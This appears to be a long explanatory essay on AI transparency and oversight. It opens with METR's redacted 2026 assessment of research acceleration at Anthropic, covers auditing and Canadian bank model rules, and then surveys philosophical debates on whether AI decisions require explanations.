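The most thorough recent look inside an AI company ran into all three problems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time people, or about half a year's work for one person.

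METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Someone who could only query the released models might have missed this. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from those models alone that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but the unreleased models ruled out that reading.

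The public can't properly check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and how they affected its findings, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

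Access also didn't remove the uncertainty. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate from test scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A regulator with this data would have faced the same range of estimates.

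During the assessment, METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was literally compatible with that estimate, but readers would hardly have guessed how close to two it was.

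Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey of model use with too few participants and poorly framed questions. An informed outsider can catch such weaknesses even if the public never sees all the evidence.

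METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it has no legal right of entry and depends on the companies it examines to grant it access. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. A public authority with legal powers could have insisted on both the check and the documents, though it might have struggled to find people able to interpret them.

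Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to give evaluators nearly the same understanding of its systems as it has itself, because it can't publish everything. It also says it has started to give a METR team access like that of employees. This is a reasonable way to handle secrets that really are dangerous or commercially valuable, but the company still decides which secrets those are.

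### Auditors in the United States and bank supervisors in Canada

In September 2026, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they added in December. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

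The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the companies' own standards have to be in place, and they have no deadline for finishing. A financial auditor checks a company's books against rules that the company didn't write. Without such rules, an AI auditor can mostly check whether the company did what it said it would do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

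In July 2026, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The financial regulator's rules, known as Guideline E-23, take effect on 1 May 2027. Banks must keep a list of their models, rate the risk of each, have people who didn't build a model review it, and monitor it in use. They have to do more for riskier models, including those they buy from other companies.

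The guideline defines a model to include machine learning, other statistical methods and formulas based on expert judgement. Unlike the AI Act, it could therefore cover a bank's hand-written lending rules as well as its neural network. The guideline also eases the regulator's staff shortage, because the regulator can examine how well a bank checks its models without analysing every model itself.

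But this regulator's main job is to keep banks financially sound. A model that lends too freely can ruin a bank, while one that wrongly refuses a few thousand reliable customers only costs it some profit. The regulator therefore has much less reason to look for wrongful refusals, the mistakes that refused applicants care about.

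## Whether explanation should be required when it costs something else

Canada's financial regulator can check whether a bank tests its models properly without finding out why a model refused a particular applicant. Some philosophers and doctors think that good testing should be enough whenever an explanation would reduce accuracy, weaken privacy or cost money. Others think that institutions owe people reasons for decisions about them even then. Much of the debate is about medicine, where a less accurate model can lead to deaths.

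### London's argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. The argument has four premises:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments without knowing how they work. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.
2. Careful tests of the results justify such treatments. A theory of why they work is less important, because medical knowledge of causes is patchy.
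3. An accurate but opaque model is in the same position as lithium.
4. If a hospital prefers a less accurate model because people can read it, some patients' diseases will go undetected.

London concludes that regulators should approve a model for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, without also requiring an explanation.

The history of medicine supports the premise about testing, because plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, but trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers also gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, and stopped the trial early when this group developed about 28% more lung cancer than the placebo group.

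But these were theories about the human body, whereas an explanation of a model describes how the model reaches its output. Suppose a skin cancer detector responds to the rulers that doctors place next to suspicious moles in photographs. Someone can discover this and distrust the detector without having any theory of cancer. London replies that people who can read a model tend to mistake its associations for causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital, which doesn't tell doctors what to do about it. That danger is real, but it is a reason to train the people who read models rather than to keep models unreadable.

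The last premise applies only where making a model readable reduces its accuracy. For data in tables, the loss is often small or zero, but for medical images, nobody has a fully readable model that is competitive with black-box models in accuracy.

### Whether testing a model is like testing a drug

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or the usual treatment and compare the results. Developers, by contrast, usually test a model on stored cases whose answers they already know. This can show that a detector finds tumours in old images, but not that patients benefit when doctors use it. London accepts this and asks for trials that compare a model with usual care, so the argument favours only models that have passed such a trial.

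A trial can show whether an AI system improves care without anyone having to explain how the system works. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in the usual way or with the help of AI. In results published in 2025, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial supports using the system to assist them but not to replace them.

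A good result in one group of patients may not carry over to another. Suppose a detector finds 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, it gives 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where only 10 of 1,000 people have a tumour, the same detector gives 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% are right. Ordinary laboratory tests have the same problem, and doctors can allow for it if they know how common the disease is.

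A model's reliance on something specific to one hospital is harder to account for. As Huang and Grote point out, test results predict later performance only if the new cases are statistically similar to the test cases. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of 27,697 patients in Michigan. It missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. When it was given a random pair of hospital stays, one with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the stay with sepsis 63% of the time, while its developer had reported 76–83%. The system used a weighted formula that the company kept secret, so poor performance at new hospitals is not limited to neural networks. Testing on local records revealed the problem, which an explanation might not have done.

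Local tests depend on someone noticing the errors. A false alarm is discovered when a biopsy finds nothing, but a missed tumour may not show for years. Some errors also pass every test on stored cases, as the asthma rule in the pneumonia model would have. London answers that the model correctly predicted who would die *under usual care*, and that the mistake is to use it to decide who needs care. This is right, but someone had to notice the difference, and the doctors did so by reading the model's rules. A trial would have revealed it too, but only after patients with asthma had been sent home and harmed.

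According to Ratti, shortcuts of this kind are hard to foresee because what a network relies on often matches no human concept. Some researchers whom Huang and Grote cite would still use explanations only as a sanity check. They think cleaning the data and detecting unfamiliar inputs prevent more errors.

### Reliability without explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view using reliabilism, the theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. You can learn the temperature from a good thermometer without knowing any physics. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had earlier proposed four kinds of evidence that a computer system is reliable: formal checks and tests of the software, stable results when conditions vary, a record of past successes and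 failures, and the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can create trust. Suppose a second program explains a skin cancer detector by listing the size, shape and colour of the mole. A doctor then has to trust that the second program, which may be just as opaque, describes the detector correctly. This is a good objection to heat maps and LIME, but it doesn't work against a short list of rules, which needs no second program, or against a counterfactual, which is easy to check.

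However, they don't think reliability settles what to do. A doctor may have every reason to believe that an 88-year-old patient has a slow-growing tumour and still have to discuss with him whether he wants surgery. The reasons for or against surgery concern his life and his wishes, and even a full explanation of the network wouldn't supply them.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised a more practical doubt in 2021. A heat map of a chest X-ray shows which areas affected a network's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. A doctor will probably assume they were the features she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough testing in many settings over explanations of single cases. Boris Babic and colleagues made a related argument the same year. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that they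 criticise readable approximations of black boxes, but not models that are readable in themselves.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. This may be true of particular tools, but experiments on people working with AI have found no general benefit. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable models by arguing that a model helps patients only through what doctors do with it. If a black box finds 95 of 100 tumours and doctors act on 80% of its correct warnings, they treat 76 patients. If a readable model finds 90 and they act on 90% of its correct warnings, they treat 81. A trial could test whether readability has this effect.

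Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against medical black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The Swedish trial is consistent with this conclusion.

### The double-standard argument

People demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, as Bonezzi (2022) reports from three experiments. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this difference is hard to justify. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects their argument but states it clearly:

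1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So this worry is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues give plenty of evidence that human decisions can be opaque. A loan officer may favor an applicant because he is well dressed, then cite his income as the reason. One review found that publicity about a case affects judges and jurors in similar ways, although both try to be impartial. Judges give reasons for their decisions, but appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness told the truth.

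People also sometimes accept poor reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people were more likely to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the request included "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. The empty reason helped when the person had five pages to copy but not when there were twenty, so people may pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations but object to demands for a machine's inner workings. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish explaining behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and aims. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends don't ask about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation of a machine's decision should likewise give the factors that counted and how much each one counted. They also think the amount of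 checking should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They would probably accept stricter rules for machines that could become far more accurate and fair than people.

The premise that human decisions are opaque is largely right, but it doesn't follow that models should only have to meet the standard humans meet now. If judges and models are both opaque, society could demand more from both, or from whichever is easier to improve.

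### The case for a double standard

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) starts from the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's control system relied on a single sensor, which had failed, and only an explanation of the system's design reveals this. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and therefore pushed it down is accurate but doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash. People can redesign software much more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for how software behaves and have more reason to inspect it.

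They also argue that some networks contain nothing like beliefs that could be given as reasons. An image network might combine the colours of several pixels into a number such as x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³ and use it to recognise dogs. No ordinary word describes this quantity, so nobody can state it as a reason. A simpler program may approximate it, but users can't tell whether the approximation is faithful.

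The plane is a good example of why engineers need design documents and records, but a weaker one for neural networks. People wrote the control system's rules and could read them after the crash, whereas nobody can read the part of a tumour detector that training produced. So the example supports traceability more than explainability. Günther and Kasirzadeh also treat the stricter standard as a default that could be set aside if it kept a valuable but opaque system out of use.

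They mention in passing that humans have a right to privacy, which protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency. Examining a network's weights does not wrong it the way scanning a judge's brain to check her reasons would wrong her.

Models also differ from officials in scale, since a single model can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court affects a whole country, and that greater impact calls for more transparency from humans too. The uniformity of a model's decisions is a harder problem for them. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants. If their errors are independent, only one reliable applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If all five use the same model, 10,000 in 100,000 are. Human errors aren't fully independent, because officers share prejudices, so the real difference is smaller. Uniformity also has an advantage,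 because the developer can test one model on many cases and correct it everywhere at once.

An official, unlike a machine, can also answer for a decision. She can take questions, reconsider, and lose her job if she lied. Zerilli and colleagues reply that officials need the threat of punishment because they have motives that can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. But answering for a decision involves more than facing punishment. An applicant refused by a bank also wants someone who can consider a new fact and change the decision. The bank can provide such a person whether or not its model is explainable.

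### What people need in order to plan and object

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, adjust their behaviour to those rules, and challenge mistakes. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or the procedure.

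Vredenburgh argues that an interest justifies a right only if the interest is important and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the burden the right imposes is tolerable. She applies this test to institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders. It would usually exclude a company that people can easily leave.

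One of her examples is IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009. The city fired teachers partly because of their scores from a complex, proprietary model, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain those scores. One of them, Sarah Wysocki, had good reviews from her school and suspected that her pupils' earlier school had inflated their test results. The model compared pupils' results with a prediction based on their earlier ones, so cheating by a previous teacher could make the next one look bad. If pupils at a true level of 50 arrive with recorded scores of 60 and the model predicts a gain of 5, their predicted score is 65. A teacher who raises them to 56 has achieved a gain of 6, more than predicted, but appears to have fallen 9 points short.

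To raise this objection, a teacher needs to know the general rule and see the old scores, but she doesn't need the weights. Vredenburgh similarly asks for explanations of the rules, the reasons for them, and what generally causes outcomes across a population, with experts whom people can consult for free. The CJEU demands more than this, since it requires an account of the procedure actually applied to a person's own data. A general account would miss an error peculiar to one case.

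*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Huang and Grote discuss other critics, who object that the right demands more of algorithms than people expect of ordinary services or public policy, and that laypeople would need statistical training to use the explanations. Access to free experts would partly answer the last objection. The comparison with ordinary services and public policy is weaker because Vredenburgh's right also covers opaque bureaucracies.

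### Who is responsible for an opaque system

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they could know and control how it would behave. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame when it causes harm. Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines or accept the gap. If explanations made the machines predictable, they would help to close the gap, and that would be a strong reason to require them.

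The main reply is that anyone who knowingly deploys a system they don't understand is responsible for that choice. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground isn't excused by not knowing what it would do. Wood and Rebera note that using an unpredictable system can be negligent if the user can foresee dangerous results. Peters (*Living with Uncertainty*, 2024) similarly argues that developers can be responsible for how their opaque systems process information, and adds that human science never removes uncertainty either.

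This reply works for the hospital that buys a detector, but less well for a doctor whom the hospital tells to use it. It also leaves open cases in which the hospital tested the detector, trained its staff and watched the results, but a patient came to harm anyway. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in such cases, as with a rare side effect of a good drug, but the patient can still get compensation. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, holds manufacturers of defective software liable for injuries without proof of fault. If a defect seems likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove, a court can presume it. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan.

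The accountability argument supports traceability and communication more directly than explainability. A court needs to know who chose the system, which version ran and what warnings the maker gave. Ratti summarises a more demanding philosophical account of human control, which requires the system to respond to the morally relevant reasons and at least some of the people involved to understand how the system works and what is at stake. A hospital that merely accepts the risk in writing would not meet that standard.

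### Gaming, leaks and trade secrets

Publishing a criterion can make it less useful. Suppose a bank has 500 loan applicants with a landline, 90% of whom repay, and 500 without one, 70% of whom repay. The bank announces that a landline earns points, and 250 of the people without one get one to earn them. If their repayment habits stay the same, the repayment rate among landline owners falls to (450 + 175) / 750, or about 83%. But if the bank rewards low debt and people pay off what they owe, they probably become safer borrowers. Gaming is therefore mainly a problem for criteria that are correlated with good outcomes but don't cause them.

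People do sometimes manipulate a score once they know its formula. In 2011 Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied the poverty score that Colombia used to decide who received welfare benefits. After local officials learned the formula, a suspicious number of families began to score just on the eligible side of the threshold. The officials seem to have done the cheating, so keeping the formula only from applicants would not have prevented it.

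Explanations can also reveal other people's data. Zerilli and colleagues reproduce a sample explanation for a car insurance customer that compares her with "Claire", who is 38, drives 850 miles a month, occasionally speeds and had an accident the following year. Even without the name, a neighbour might recognise Claire. Reza Shokri and colleagues showed in 2021 that some explanations based on a model's gradients help an attacker work out whether a given person was in the training data. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, this would reveal that the person had been diagnosed with cancer.

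Companies worry that explanations will reveal their formulas to competitors. A formula that computes a score as a weighted sum of 20 facts has 21 unknown numbers, the 20 weights and a constant. A competitor who sees only the scores needs 21 well-chosen applications to work them out. If each explanation lists the exact weights and the score, one application is enough. An explanation that names only the four main reasons reveals much less.

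*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* weighs these costs and concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should get full transparency. This protects Claire and the company, provided the oversight body has staff who can use the information. But it doesn't justify telling the applicant nothing. Under Vredenburgh's test, a cost is tolerable if the arrangement is justifiable to everyone it affects. Claire has a good objection to appearing in a stranger's letter, but the bank has a much weaker one to telling an applicant which of her own debts it counted.

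Requiring explanations can also make experts less honest. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's criticism that public transparency pushes experts to hide their real reasons and invent others. A parole board might release someone because an experienced member trusts him, but cite a course he completed because that sounds more objective. Confidential review by other experts would reduce this pressure, but it would also keep the public from seeing bad reasons.

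### Seeing a system and governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that people can see into a system and still be unable to govern it. Disclosure changes little if the people who receive it have no power to act. A company can release so many documents that nobody finds the important one. Published code describes a system at one moment, and the system may change the next day. Disclosure can also leave individuals to do the supervising, and they then seem to have consented to whatever they failed to read.

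They recommend looking across a system as well as inside it, at the people, companies and rules that make it work. In the case of the misread CV, inspecting the model's weights would not have shown that a manager raised the threshold or that the recruiter hadn't read the applications. Even someone who found this out would need an employer, court or regulator able to reverse the refusals.

This is a strong argument that transparency isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that transparency is unnecessary. A regulator that can fine a company still has to find out what the company did. In practice, this means deciding who should act on a disclosure before deciding what it should contain.

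### A tumour detector, a parole score and a film recommender

Applied to three systems, the arguments lead to these demands:

| | Those who think tested accuracy is enough | Those who think explanations are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector | Traceability and communication | The same, plus explanations for doctors |
| Parole score | Traceability and communication | All three, with reasons for the prisoner |
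| Film recommender | Brief communication | Brief communication, with an optional general explanation |

London's argument is strongest for the tumour detector. A biopsy or later illness can eventually show whether it was right, and the patient mainly wants it to be right. Vredenburgh's argument has less force here, because a patient can't get a healthy scan by following rules. Both sides would want records of the image and the model version, and error rates for different patient groups. They disagree about whether the doctor also needs to know why the network flagged a spot. If the network marks the spot, she can examine it herself, which is often more useful than a doubtful explanation of why the network flagged it. When the network misses a tumour, she has no marked spot to examine, so the hospital has to follow up patients with clear scans.

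The case for explanation is much stronger for the parole score. The prisoner can't choose another parole board, and he needs to know what would improve his chances and whether his record is correct. Accuracy is also harder to establish, because the board never learns what the people it kept in prison would have done, and an arrest isn't proof of a crime. Requiring an explanation should sacrifice little accuracy, since short formulas predict about as well as COMPAS. Prisoners can't easily game a score based on age and past convictions, though they could learn the best answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes. Zerilli and colleagues would put parole and medical screening under the same strict checks of performance, but a prisoner has a claim to reasons that a patient being screened doesn't. Even a very accurate score might rely on something that should never keep a person in prison,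 such as his neighbourhood.

Viewers don't need an individual justification for a bad suggestion from a film recommender, because they can ignore it or cancel the subscription. Zerilli and colleagues think a general certificate of quality may be enough. It is still reasonable to tell viewers if the service promotes its own films. An explanation can even do harm. If "because you watched" a film about divorce appears on a shared television, the rest of the family may learn something private about the viewer.
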